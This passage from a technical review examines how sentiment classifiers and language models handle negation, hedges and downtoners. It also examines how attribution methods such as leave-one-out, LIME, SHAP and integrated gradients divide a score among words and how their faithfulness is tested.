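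Parts of this order are open to dispute. "Not great" and "not ideal" are close together, and a reader used to understatement might take "perhaps not ideal" as a polite way of saying "terrible". "Slightly disappointing" is missing from the ladder because readers could reasonably put it on either side of "not great". A fair test therefore starts with people:

1. Write many ladders about different subjects, including ladders of praise, such as "superb", "good", "not bad" and "perhaps not bad".
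2. Ask readers to rate every version, and keep only the pairs whose ratings differ by more than the least perceptible difference.
3. Score each version with the classifier, using logits or unsqueezed sums where possible.
4. Count how many pairs are in the readers' order, tied or reversed, and check the labels separately.

Five versions make ten pairs. Classifier A has all ten in order. Classifier B has six in order and four ties, because it treats "terrible" like "bad" and gives the three mildest versions one score. Classifier C has nine in order and one reversed, since it rates "not great" below "bad". A common summary is Kendall's tau:

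tau = (pairs in order − pairs reversed) / all pairs

This measure is 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.8 for C. C looks better than B, even though only C gives a complaint a positive score.

Softening usually makes a sentence longer, so some control versions in a ladder test should add words that don't soften, as in "The service in Denver last Tuesday was terrible". These controls help separate the effect of softening from the effect of length. The hedges should also vary. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that language models, when asked to add hedges of several types, relied on a few specific cues for each type, so a ladder test with hedges written this way might measure only the classifier's response to a few words such as "perhaps".

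The readers in the second step may not need full sentences. Bostan and Klinger (2019), in *Exploring Fine-Tuned Embeddings that Model Intensifiers for Emotion Analysis*, collected ratings for 266 phrases such as "kinda happy" and "not scared". Some raters saw the phrase alone and others saw it in a whole tweet. The two sets of ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 over six emotions. This is some evidence that phrase ratings carry over to sentences, but the phrases contained emotion words and no hedges such as "I think".

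In the same ratings, "so happy" scored 0.73 for joy on a scale from −1 to 1, "kinda happy" 0.53 and "not happy" −0.52. For fear, "so scared" scored 0.83, "kinda scared" 0.71 and "not scared" −0.66. Replacing "so" with "kinda" lowered the scores by 0.20 and 0.12, while replacing "kinda" with "not" lowered them by 1.05 and 1.37. A classifier can handle every "not" correctly and still be too coarse to detect the smaller change from "so" to "kinda".

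### Intensifiers and downtoners in trained models

Qian and colleagues gave their LSTM a learned table for each intensifier, as they did for each negator. On five-label film-review sentences that contained an intensifier, the full model was 53.2% accurate, compared with 50.0% without the penalty that uses these tables. With two labels, the figures were 87.1% and 85.2%.

With two possible labels, an ordinary LSTM without these penalties correctly classified 83.2% of reviews with intensifiers. This was well above its accuracy on reviews with negators, probably because misreading an intensifier rarely produces the wrong label when there are only two.

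Qian and colleagues also counted how the predicted label of a phrase changed when they added an intensifier. These are the counts they discuss:

| Intensifier | Change in label | Phrases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| very | negative to very negative | 20 | – |
| most | negative to very negative | 21 | "most irresponsible picture" |
| most | positive to very positive | 21 | "most famous author" |
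| most | neutral to negative | 13 | "most plain" |
| most | neutral to positive | 12 | "most closely" |

The first three rows show the expected effect of an intensifier. In the last two, "most" seems to add sentiment to phrases that had none. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because "plain" can be a criticism mild enough to count as neutral on a five-label scale. The change for "most closely" looks more like over-sensitivity.

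Other phrases kept their label. Qian and colleagues attribute some of these cases to a weak intensifier ("most traditional") and others to failures of the model ("most vital"). They did not compare the changes with human ratings of the same phrases, so the counts do not give an error rate. Nearly all the words they list as examples, such as "absolutely" and "completely", are strengtheners, so the experiment is a poor guide to downtoners. Its one result on softened criticism is that the model moved "not so good" only as far as neutral, although most readers would probably read it as a complaint.

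Strohm and Klinger (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Role of Amplifiers, Downtoners, and Negations*, studied downtoners directly, but for emotions instead of sentiment. They collected 1.44 million tweets and used the tweets' hashtags, such as #happy or #fear, as labels for six emotions. Their classifier ignored word order, so it could not connect "slightly" with "sad" on its own. They then marked words that closely followed a modifier, which made "sad" after a downtoner a separate feature.

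The marking helped most on tweets with downtoners, where the average F1 over the six emotions rose from 45.6 to 51.1. It rose by 1.5 points on tweets with negations and by 0.6 on tweets with amplifiers (words that strengthen).

However, more than half of the gain for downtoners comes from disgust, which had just 25 test tweets. The classifier went from finding one of them (4%) to finding four (16%). Without disgust, the average gain would be 3.0 points, nearly all from anger. The experiment is evidence that downtoners carry useful information, but not that they matter more than negations.

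Strohm and Klinger also built a simple model that learns how much each emotion word adds to each emotion, with separate weights for plain, amplified, downtoned and negated words. Amplifying a joy word doubled its weight for joy, and amplifying a fear word raised its weight for fear from 1.9 to 3.6. Downtoned words mostly had lower weights than plain words but higher weights than negated ones, and they did not switch to the opposite emotion. The researchers describe downtoners as partly a "light version" of negation.

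This pattern is desirable in a classifier, but its meaning is limited because a hashtag records which emotion the author chose, not how strong it was. A low weight for "slightly sad" shows that the phrase is weaker evidence of a #sad hashtag, not necessarily that the sadness is milder. Some weights also reflect gaps in the data. The largest, −4.3, links downtoned sadness to the absence of anger, probably because almost no angry tweet in the set contained such a phrase.

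Bostan and Klinger tested a model that predicts the strength of an emotion, which is closer to what the ladder requires. The model was a neural network that took a fixed vector for each word as input and was trained on tweets with human intensity scores. On ordinary tweets, its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings. On tweets full of phrases like "kinda happy", the correlation was between 0.18 and 0.23, depending on the word vectors. Adding vectors for whole phrases or parts of words raised it to at most 0.31.

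The drop suggests that the model predicted much of the intensity from the emotion word and relied little on the modifier. The drop may exaggerate the problem, since the ordinary tweets probably resembled the training data more closely. The researchers did not test networks such as BERT, whose vector for "happy" depends on the surrounding words, but expected them to do better.

### "Pretty", "quite" and other ambiguous modifiers

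Some modifiers, such as "quite", can either strengthen or weaken the word that follows. Bostan and Klinger class "fairly", "pretty" and "quite" as compromisers, a moderate kind of downtoner. That fits "quite good", which many readers take as weaker than "very good", but "quite perfect" means "completely perfect". "Quite" can mean "to a fair degree" before "good" because "good" has no upper limit, but not before "perfect", which is already at the limit. British and American readers also often disagree about how strong "quite good" is.

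A scorer that gives each modifier one fixed effect will therefore be wrong about "quite" part of the time. "Pretty" can also be an adjective. If a dictionary gives it a positive value for phrases such as "a pretty room", a simple scorer will also add that value to "pretty bad" and rate the complaint as milder than it is.

Researchers can screen out some of these words. Strohm and Klinger took 100 tweets for each candidate and kept the word only if it was a modifier in more than half of them. This removed "too", which often means "also". The screening doesn't help with "quite", which Strohm and Klinger list as a downtoner, because it is nearly always a modifier but not always the same kind.

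Small changes in the surrounding words can also alter a modifier's effect. "A little surprise" means mild surprise, but "little surprise" means close to none, and phrases of that kind disturbed the weights in Strohm and Klinger's model. "Just" was the most frequent downtoner in Bostan and Klinger's tweets, but it sometimes strengthens the word it modifies, as in "just awful". It is safest to keep such words off a ladder unless readers have rated them in the exact sentence the classifier will see.

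### Language models on negated and speculative sentences

*Is ChatGPT a Good Sentiment Analyzer?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compares ChatGPT with versions of BERT fine-tuned on each dataset, using sentences that contain negation or speculation. ChatGPT, a GPT-3.5 model from March 2023, received only an instruction. The models labelled the sentiment of whole sentences from film reviews. For restaurant and laptop reviews, they labelled the sentiment towards one named feature, such as a computer's graphics. The table gives their accuracy.

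| Reviews | BERT, standard test | BERT, negation | BERT, speculation | ChatGPT, standard test | ChatGPT, negation | ChatGPT, speculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 95% | 91% | 92% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Restaurants | 84% | 71% | 64% | 84% | 80% | 77% |
| Laptops | 78% | 60% | 41% | 76% | 73% | 47% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is more robust than BERT and that speculation is harder than negation. The restaurant and laptop results support both conclusions, but the film results support neither, because the two models tied on both negated and speculative sentences, and both did slightly better on the speculative ones. The film comparison is weak because the set has only 88 speculative sentences, of which each model got 81 right, so one sentence changes a model's score by more than one percentage point.

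The sets are also only loosely about negation and hedging. The researchers selected sentences for the film sets by keyword. Their speculation keywords include "if", "hope" and "should" as well as "might", and their negation keywords include "but" and "although", so a sentence with no negation could end up in the negation set. The sets also have no minimal pairs, so a wrong answer on a sentence with "might" could be caused by something other than that word.

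The film test also has only two labels, so a model could ignore the hedge in "might be good" and still achieve perfect accuracy. The laptop scores suggest that speculation causes serious problems when the task is harder, but label accuracy doesn't measure how far a hedge moves a sentiment score.

### What happens when a whole text is hedged

Few experiments have measured how a hedge alone changes a sentiment score. The nearest recent evidence comes from quality ratings. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each in a more confident and a less confident style. The less confident versions had more hedges (13.6 per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8) and fewer boosters (words that signal certainty). Six language models reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

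| Model | Average rating, confident | Average rating, hedged | Confident version higher | Hedged version higher | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 4.5 | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 7.7 | 36% | 10% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 55% | 19% | 26% |

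All six models rated the confident versions higher than the hedged ones. Hedging seems to have lowered ratings more than confidence raised them. The hedged versions scored significantly below the original papers with every model, while the confident versions scored significantly above the originals with only two. The researchers also tested changes to hedges and boosters separately on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Adding hedges to a confident version lowered its ratings from all three models. Removing boosters significantly changed the ratings only from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

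The shifts are small for a single paper. With a rating of 4.5 as the acceptance threshold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of papers and only the hedged version of 2.8%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 15.1% and 10.1%. Some of these flips are noise. In another part of the study, the rewrites differed in how native the English sounded. This had no significant effect on ratings, but Gemini's decisions still flipped about 11% of the time in each direction, so most of its flips in the hedging comparison would probably have happened anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 21.0% is far above its rate of about 8% in the native-English comparison.

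Macharla Vasu and colleagues treat the lower ratings as a bias, on the grounds that the science had not changed. Their checks mostly support this, but the hedged versions scored lowest on a measure of factual consistency with the original, at 0.895 out of 1. It is difficult to hedge a factual claim heavily without also claiming less. In one of their examples, "while preserving" the content became "while seeking to preserve" it. A method that seeks to do something may not succeed, so a careful reviewer could reasonably rate the hedged claim lower.

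The study measured ratings of a paper's quality rather than sentiment, and its results fit two explanations that predict different sentiment scores. Language models might score hedged judgements closer to neutral, as readers do with modals. Or they might count hedging itself as negative and give any hedged text a lower score.

Both explanations predict that "The service was perhaps good" will score below "The service was good", but their predictions differ for complaints. "Perhaps disappointing" should score above "disappointing" if hedges move the score towards neutral, and below it if hedges count as negative. A test of hedged rewrites therefore has to include negative sentences. The only hint so far from sentiment classifiers is a handful of DynaSent examples, such as the pricey lunch that a classifier labelled neutral, which suggest that hedges move the score towards neutral.

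### How finely language models can score

A prompted model may give "not great" and "bad" the same score of −3 even if it can identify "not great" as milder. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) observed this kind of rounding in a different task. Tabach gave Claude Haiku 4.5 requests such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had it choose the new share of working time. The requests used ten different words, from "slightly" to "drastically", and each ran 30 times at the least random setting.

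The answers mostly followed the order that Tabach expected, with a rank correlation of 0.845, but the ten words produced only five different typical answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" gave 0.50 in every run. The strongest words gave 0.70, and most of the others fell in between. "Moderately" gave 0.45, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model treated the word as an instruction to be moderate.

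The starting point also mattered. When the request gave 75% as the share of time already spent on innovation, the typical answer was 80% for all ten words. A sentiment scale may have the same problem near its ends. If "terrible" already scores −5 on a scale from −5 to 5, "absolutely terrible" cannot score lower.

Tabach's results come from one model and one task, choosing a budget, which is not the same as rating an opinion. Nobody had checked the expected order of the words with people, either. Earlier evidence on sentiment is more encouraging, since GPT-4 agreed closely with human ratings of phrases on a scale from −100 to 100. But close agreement over a wide range of phrases doesn't guarantee that a model separates neighbouring steps, because a model could round every rating to the nearest 10 and still agree very well overall.

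Drift towards neutral is harder to document. Tabach suggests that 0.50 may be a safe default that the model picks when a word provides little evidence of sentiment, but does not establish the cause. Sometimes the instruction is the more likely cause. Chen's prompt told the model to be conservative and to prefer "neutral" if unsure. That is sensible if false alarms are a serious problem, but it could push the mild and hedged sentences on a ladder into the neutral category. Tests of hedging should run the prompt both with and without such a line.

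Variation between runs is another limit. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each of six models review ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of the ratings for the same paper was about 0.5 points for four of the models, 0.85 for GLM-4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The average effect of hedging was smaller than this variation for every model, but it was detectable because the noise largely cancels over 504 papers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, noise would typically move the average difference by only about 0.03, while the measured difference was 0.4.

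A ladder with a few sentences needs repeated runs instead. If σ is the standard deviation of a single score and each version gets n runs, the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of

σ × √(2/n)

To detect a gap of 0.25 points, where the gap must be at least twice this standard deviation, each version needs 32 runs if σ = 0.5 and about 197 if σ = 1.24.

Averaging extra runs helps only if the scores vary, because a model that gives two versions the same number every time also gives them the same average. Adding randomness may not restore the difference. When Tabach repeated the experiment at a more random setting, the answers spread out but the lost distinctions did not return. A researcher can instead show the model both versions together and ask which is more negative, much as best-worst scaling does with people. That avoids rounding, but language models' judgements can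 depend on an answer's position, so each pair should appear in both orders.

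## How attribution methods divide a score among words

An attribution is a number that represents how much one word contributed to a classifier's output. People use attributions to check whether a sentiment classifier relies on sensible words, often by colouring each word in a sentence according to its number. Word-list scorers hardly need them, because anyone can look up what each word adds in the code. A trained network's logit for "not good" depends on the two words in combination, so an attribution method needs a rule for dividing their joint effect between them, and different rules can give the same word opposite signs.

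### Four methods

In the formulas below, f(x) is the logit for text x, and a higher logit is more positive.

Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion, deletes one word and measures the change:

attribution of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

A positive result means the word raised the logit, given all the other words in the text. Each word needs one extra run of the classifier. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) replaced these runs with one calculation based on the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a word's vector changes. In their experiments, this calculation selected the same words for removal as the separate runs did.

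LIME creates many versions of the text with different words missing, runs the classifier on each one, and fits a simple sum to the results:

f(version) ≈ b₀ + the sum of bᵢ over the words still present

The fit gives more weight to versions that resemble the original text. Each coefficient bᵢ is word i's attribution and can be read as the word's typical effect in similar texts.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The method starts with an empty text, adds the words one at a time, and notes how much the logit changes when word i arrives. It then averages over every possible order of adding them:

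φᵢ = average over all orders of [f(words already added, plus i) − f(words already added)]

SHAP applies this idea to classifiers. According to *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), it finds the values with a weighted regression much like LIME's, but with different weights. An exact answer requires the classifier's output on every subset of the words, and 30 words have over a billion subsets. The software therefore uses a sample of them, so two runs on the same text can rank the words differently.

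Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the network. It starts from a baseline, such as a text whose word vectors are all zero, and moves in a straight line to the real vectors. With x for the real vectors, x′ for the baseline and α for the position along the line:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The method gradually changes all the words together from the baseline to the actual input, measures at each point how strongly the logit responds to word i, and adds up the responses. A word's vector contains many numbers, so the word's attribution is the sum of their attributions. Software approximates the integral with a limited number of steps, often a few dozen or fewer.

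Shapley values and integrated gradients always sum to f(x) − f(baseline), the text's logit minus the baseline's. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, calls this property completeness. Leave-one-out and LIME do not guarantee it.

Completeness guarantees that the method neither loses part of the score nor counts it twice, but the total depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an empty text and the network gives it a logit of 0.6, the attributions for a text with a logit of 3.0 must sum to 2.4. A black image is a natural baseline for a photograph, but it is hard to find an equivalent for a sentence, as *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out.

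### "Not good" by hand

Suppose a classifier gives the following logits, all invented, and treat "not good" as the whole text.

| Text | Logit |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| "good" | 2.0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "not good" | −1.5 |

In leave-one-out, deleting "not" leaves "good", so the attribution of "not" is −1.5 − 2.0 = −3.5. Deleting "good" leaves "not", so the attribution of "good" is −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.0. The two attributions sum to −4.5, three times the actual logit of −1.5.

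For Shapley values, there are only two orders in which to add the words.

| Order | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "good" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| "good" first | −3.5 | +2.0 |
| Average | −2.0 | +0.5 |

These averages sum to −1.5, as completeness requires.

"Good" therefore scores −1.0 by leave-one-out and +0.5 by Shapley values. Both figures are calculated correctly. Leave-one-out measures the effect of "good" only when "not" is present, and there it makes the text more negative. Shapley values average that effect with the effect of "good" alone, which raises the logit by 2.0, so the result is positive.

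The interaction between the words, meaning the part of the logit that neither word produces alone, accounts for the whole difference:

interaction = f("not good") − f("not") − f("good") + f(empty) = −1.5 + 0.5 − 2.0 + 0 = −3.0

Leave-one-out counts the −3.0 interaction twice, because it adds the full amount to each word's effect when alone. This gives −0.5 − 3.0 = −3.5 for "not" and 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0 for "good". Shapley values add half of the interaction to each word's effect when alone. The equal split is a convention, since the four logits don't determine which word the interaction belongs to.

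The values LIME assigns to "not" and "good" depend on how it weights the four texts, a setting that few users would think to check. With invented weights of 1 for "not good", 0.5 for each single word and 0.1 for the empty text, the best fit gives "not" −2.9 and "good" −0.4. With equal weights, the sign of "good" changes, and LIME gives the same values as Shapley, −2.0 for "not" and +0.5 for "good".

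Integrated gradients also uses the network's output between the four texts, when the words are only partly faded in. Let a and b run from 0 to 1 as "not" and "good" fade in. One function that matches all four logits is

f = −0.5a + 2b − 3ab

When both words fade in together, integrated gradients gives −2.0 for "not" and +0.5 for "good", the same as Shapley. Replacing 3ab with 3ab² doesn't change the four logits, but it changes the attributions to −1.5 for "not" and 0 for "good". Two networks could therefore produce the same logit for every version of a text that anyone could write and still have different integrated gradients.

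Signs can also differ simply because many tools measure contributions to the predicted label instead of to "positive". If the predicted label is "negative", these tools give "not" a positive number, so comparing two coloured sentences requires knowing which convention each one uses.

### How much of the score goes to one word

Two simple measures describe how concentrated a set of attributions is. Each word's share is the size of its attribution, ignoring the sign, divided by the total size over all words:

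sᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ|φⱼ|

The first measure is the largest share. For the Shapley values above, "not" has 2.0 out of 2.5, or 80%. The second is the effective number of words:

effective number = 1 / Σsᵢ²

The effective number of words is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If two words have 80% and 20% of the score, it is 1 / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47. It would be 1 if one word had the whole score and 10 if ten words had equal shares. It depends on both the top word's share and how the rest is spread. If the top word has 50%, the effective number is 2 when one other word has the rest, but 3.6 when ten others have 5% each.

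Both measures depend on the attribution method as well as the classifier. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one adjective may change nothing because the other two remain. Suppose any one of the three adjectives is enough to produce a logit of 3, and adding the others doesn't change it. Leave-one-out then gives every adjective a score of zero, so its shares are undefined. Shapley values give each adjective 1, for a top share of 33% and an effective number of 3. Leave-one-out overstates the effect of words that work together, as in "not good", and misses the effect of words that could replace each other.

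Researchers more often report which words get high attributions than how concentrated the attributions are. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, April 2026) compared three methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on film-review sentences. Integrated gradients consistently highlighted adjectives, negations and intensifiers, such as "wonderful" and "engaging" in a positive review. SHAP also found sentiment words, but its results were noisier and changed with the settings. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, often favoured punctuation, common function words and the marker at the start of the text.

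Kancharla concludes that integrated gradients was the most reliable of the three methods. That conclusion is based on inspecting examples, partly for whether the highlighted words could plausibly influence the prediction. A method that always highlighted adjectives would do well on that criterion even if the network relied on something else.

Parts of words can also receive high attributions. Truong and colleagues applied integrated gradients to single words and found high attributions on negative prefixes and suffixes that made a word's sentiment negative. They found no clear pattern when the models had to decide whether a word contained a negation.

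An attribution method can mislead users when it concentrates the score on one word. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (January 2026), Huang and Chan took a long negative film review containing the phrase "very little positive" and highlighted the 10% of words that each of several methods scored highest. Their method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, highlighted the whole phrase. The others tended to highlight "positive" by itself or words near it, so a user would see "positive" marked as a main reason for a negative label.

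That highlight may be correct. "Little" makes the phrase negative only because it applies to "positive", so both words matter, just as "good" matters in "not good". But the highlight doesn't show that the network treated "positive" as praise. The researchers also chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

Long reviews appear to spread the sentiment over many words. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, deleted the 10% of words with the highest attributions from movie reviews. A fine-tuned BERT still gave its original label an average probability of 77.7%. Either the sentiment did not depend on a few words, or the attribution methods missed the words that mattered. In a short sentence, one word may receive most of the attribution because it is the only sentiment word. That is a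 reason to test the word, but it doesn't prove that the classifier relies on it too much.

### Why a large attribution does not predict the effect of a swap

Attribution methods compare scores with a word present and absent, while most minimal edits replace the word with another. The table gives invented logits for four changes to "not" in "not good". The unchanged phrase has a logit of −1.5, and the Shapley value of "not" is −2.0.

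| Change | Result | Logit | Score shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete "not" | "good" | 2.0 | +3.5 |
| replace it with a blank token | "(blank) good" | 0.9 | +2.4 |
| replace it with "never" | "never good" | −1.4 | +0.1 |
| replace it with "very" | "very good" | 2.6 | +4.1 |

A single attribution cannot predict all four shifts. "Not" is the most important word in the text, but replacing it with "never" barely changes the score because "never" is also a negation.

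Deleting or blanking a word can also change the output for a reason unrelated to the word's meaning. The altered text may look unlike anything in the training data, and networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar text. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier labelled positive with a probability of 0.979. Blanking out the comma after "clearly" lowered the probability to 0.890. The comma looked important because the odds of "positive" fell from about 47 to 1 to 8 to 1.

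Their alternative, input marginalisation, tries likely words in place of the original one and averages the results:

p(label without word i) = Σ p(w | the other words) × p(label | text with w in place of word i)

The method replaces a word with alternatives and averages the classifier's probability for the label, weighting each alternative by the probability BERT assigns it in that position. The word's attribution is the log odds of the label for the original text minus the log odds for this average. On 500 sentences, the average attribution of neutral words was 0.053 with this method, compared with 0.175 when words were blanked out.

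Input marginalisation also detected softening that blanking missed. In two negative sentences, "bit" made "disappointing" less negative, and the method gave "bit" a negative contribution to the label "negative". It could do so because the likely replacements for "bit" include stronger words such as "very". These replacements are a better comparison than a blank for studying downtoners.

An average over replacements still does not predict the effect of any particular one. In the same sentence, replacing the comma with "a" left the probability at 0.977, while replacing it with "not" lowered it to 0.457 and flipped the label. BERT assigned "not" a probability of only 0.2% in that position, so that replacement hardly affects the average. Replacing a word or comma can therefore reverse the prediction even when its attribution is almost zero.

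The likely replacements can also hide how much the score depends on a word. If BERT predicts another positive adjective in place of "great", most replacements will leave the score high, and "great" will look unimportant even if it is the only praise in the text.

The only reliable way to learn the effect of a swap is to make it and run the classifier again. Attributions can then help explain the result. If the method is complete and both texts use the same baseline, the changes in the attributions sum exactly to the score shift. Adding "not" to "good" lowers the logit from 2.0 to −1.5, a shift of −3.5. The Shapley value of "not" accounts for −2.0 of this. The other −1.5, almost half the shift, comes from "good", whose value falls from 2.0 to 0.5 even though the word itself did not change.

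### Deleting the unimportant words

If attributions identify the words that matter, removing the others should leave a short text that makes sense. Feng and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call input reduction:

1. Calculate each word's importance, defined as the fall in the probability of the predicted label when that word is removed.
2. Delete the least important word.
3. Repeat until any further deletion would change the prediction.

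In an invented example, the classifier gives "not good" a 0.82 probability of being negative. Removing "not" lowers this to 0.12 and flips the label, while removing "good" lowers it only to 0.62. Input reduction therefore deletes "good" and leaves "not", which readers would not recognise as an opinion on its own.

Feng and colleagues found such leftovers in three other tasks: answering questions about a passage, answering questions about an image, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The texts shrank to between 1.5 and 2.3 words on average. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", yet the model gave the same correct answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People's score on the passage questions, however, fell from 80.6 with the full questions to 31.7 with the reduced ones. When people had to choose between the reduced text and one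 with words deleted at random, they chose each about equally often.

The reduced texts show that a word's importance can change abruptly as other words are removed. In one question, deleting a single unimportant word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important. The colours on a sentence therefore apply to that exact wording, and a minimal edit elsewhere in the text may change them. The reduced texts do not show that the original attributions were wrong. Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the models, which had not learned to assign low confidence to nonsense.

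The researchers then trained the models to be uncertain about the reduced texts. For passage questions, reduction now stopped at an average of 5.0 words, up from 2.3. The increases were smaller on the other two tasks, and accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed. None of the tasks involved sentiment, where a one-word remainder is less suspicious. A reduction to "Denver" would still be cause for concern, but a reduction to "terrible" would not, because that word alone is enough for a reader to call a review negative.

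### When methods disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of 25 data scientists said they often saw attribution methods disagree, and 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction. In a separate study with 24 participants, 86% of responses showed that people either chose between conflicting methods by a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite, or didn't know how to choose.

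The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, but 24 of the 25 said that the values could not be compared between methods. Krishna and colleagues turned these views into measures. One is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common, and another counts only those that also have the same sign. For "not good", leave-one-out and Shapley values agree on the top two words and their order but disagree on the sign of "good", which a comparison of highlighted words alone would miss.

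Attribution methods also disagree over signs in practice. *Behind the [MASK]*, a 2026 paper on detecting dementia from speech transcripts, took the 20 tokens with the strongest integrated gradients and checked their signs with SHAP. Only 11 matched, about as many as expected by chance, although the two methods highlighted the same broad types of word. Signs may match more often for sentiment classifiers, because sentiment words have clearer meanings than the fillers and description words in those transcripts.

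Zafar and colleagues also describe a test on two networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights. Integrated gradients and SHAP may each rank words differently for the two networks, even if the networks make the same predictions. The researchers regard this as a weakness of the methods, but the two networks may use different words to reach the same labels. On texts of several sentences, attributions for whole sentences were more stable than those for tokens. Sentence attributions are of little help with a minimal edit, though, because they don't isolate the effect of one word.

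Agreement between attribution methods does not show that they are accurate either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied sentiment classification with GPT-2 small. They attributed the result to features of the model's internal activity instead of to words, then switched features off or strengthened them and measured the effect on the logit difference. The attribution methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but poorly with the measured effects. Similar methods can share an error, for example because they all rely on gradients.

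### Testing whether attributions are faithful

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the classifier actually relies on. Nobody has a list of the true contributions to compare it with, so researchers usually delete words and observe the output. Two measures are standard:

- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in the probability of the predicted label after deleting the highest-ranked words. Higher is better.
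- **Sufficiency** is the fall after keeping only the highest-ranked words. Lower is better, although some papers reverse the sign.

If an attribution method ranks "not" first in "not good", its comprehensiveness is 0.82 − 0.12 = 0.70 and its sufficiency is 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20. On a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, Zhou and Shah measured an average comprehensiveness of 0.68 for LIME, 0.61 for SHAP, 0.53 for integrated gradients and 0.51 for leave-one-out. Random rankings scored 0.22, because deleting enough words damages a sentence whichever words they are.

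A raw score has no obvious threshold for success, so *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares each set of highlighted words with 50 random sets of the same size. It keeps only the highlighted words and counts how often they preserve more of the prediction than a random set does. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, English dataset and method, the highlighted words beat the random sets less than half the time. Most of these failures involved gradients, which often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest. On short film-review sentences, gradients did worse than chance for five of the seven models.

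The result also depends on whether the other words are deleted or replaced. In an example from the same paper, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive probability of 0.78, and the highlighted words are "gorgeous" and "seductive". When the other words are deleted, the probability is 0.72, and the pair beats 92% of random sets. When they are replaced with words from other texts, as in "gorgeous a seductive an", the probability is 0.61, and the pair beats only 68%. On long reviews, highlighted words often did better with replacement than with deletion, perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves barely readable text. For one Llama model, they won 71% of comparisons with deletion and 92% with replacement.

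Huang and Chan found a bias in a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. The test keeps more words for a method that assigns higher scores overall, which preserves more of the prediction whether or not the method ranks the words well. On long film reviews, the test kept about 80 words on average with random scores and about 18 with integrated gradients, and random scores ranked second of eight methods on sufficiency.

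After the researchers made every method keep the same expected number of words, all of them beat random scores on sufficiency for short film-review sentences. On comprehensiveness, random scores beat every method for one of the two language models tested and every method except Grad-ELLM for the other. Some of these gaps were tiny (0.312 for random scores against 0.315 for Grad-ELLM), but the result gives little reason to read much into a sentence whose words are coloured by their attribution scores.

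Faithfulness scores can also be manipulated. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper around a fine-tuned BERT that detects whether words have been deleted from a text. For complete reviews, it returns BERT's normal answer. If the highlighted words are missing, it lowers the probability of the original label to zero, and if only the highlighted words remain, it raises the probability to one. The wrapper increased the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights on movie reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or highlights for complete reviews. Randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

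A company could use this trick to make a classifier look well explained, but an honest developer is unlikely to do so by accident. Zhou and Shah examined a more ordinary kind of optimisation, which leaves the classifier unchanged and searches for the word ranking with the best combined score. The search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.74, higher than any standard method. Its rankings looked sensible and did well on several other tests, so the researchers recommend using it as an attribution method. Its success shows that a method can get a high score by optimising for it, which is another reason not to treat such a score as independent evidence.

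### Attributions for pairs of words

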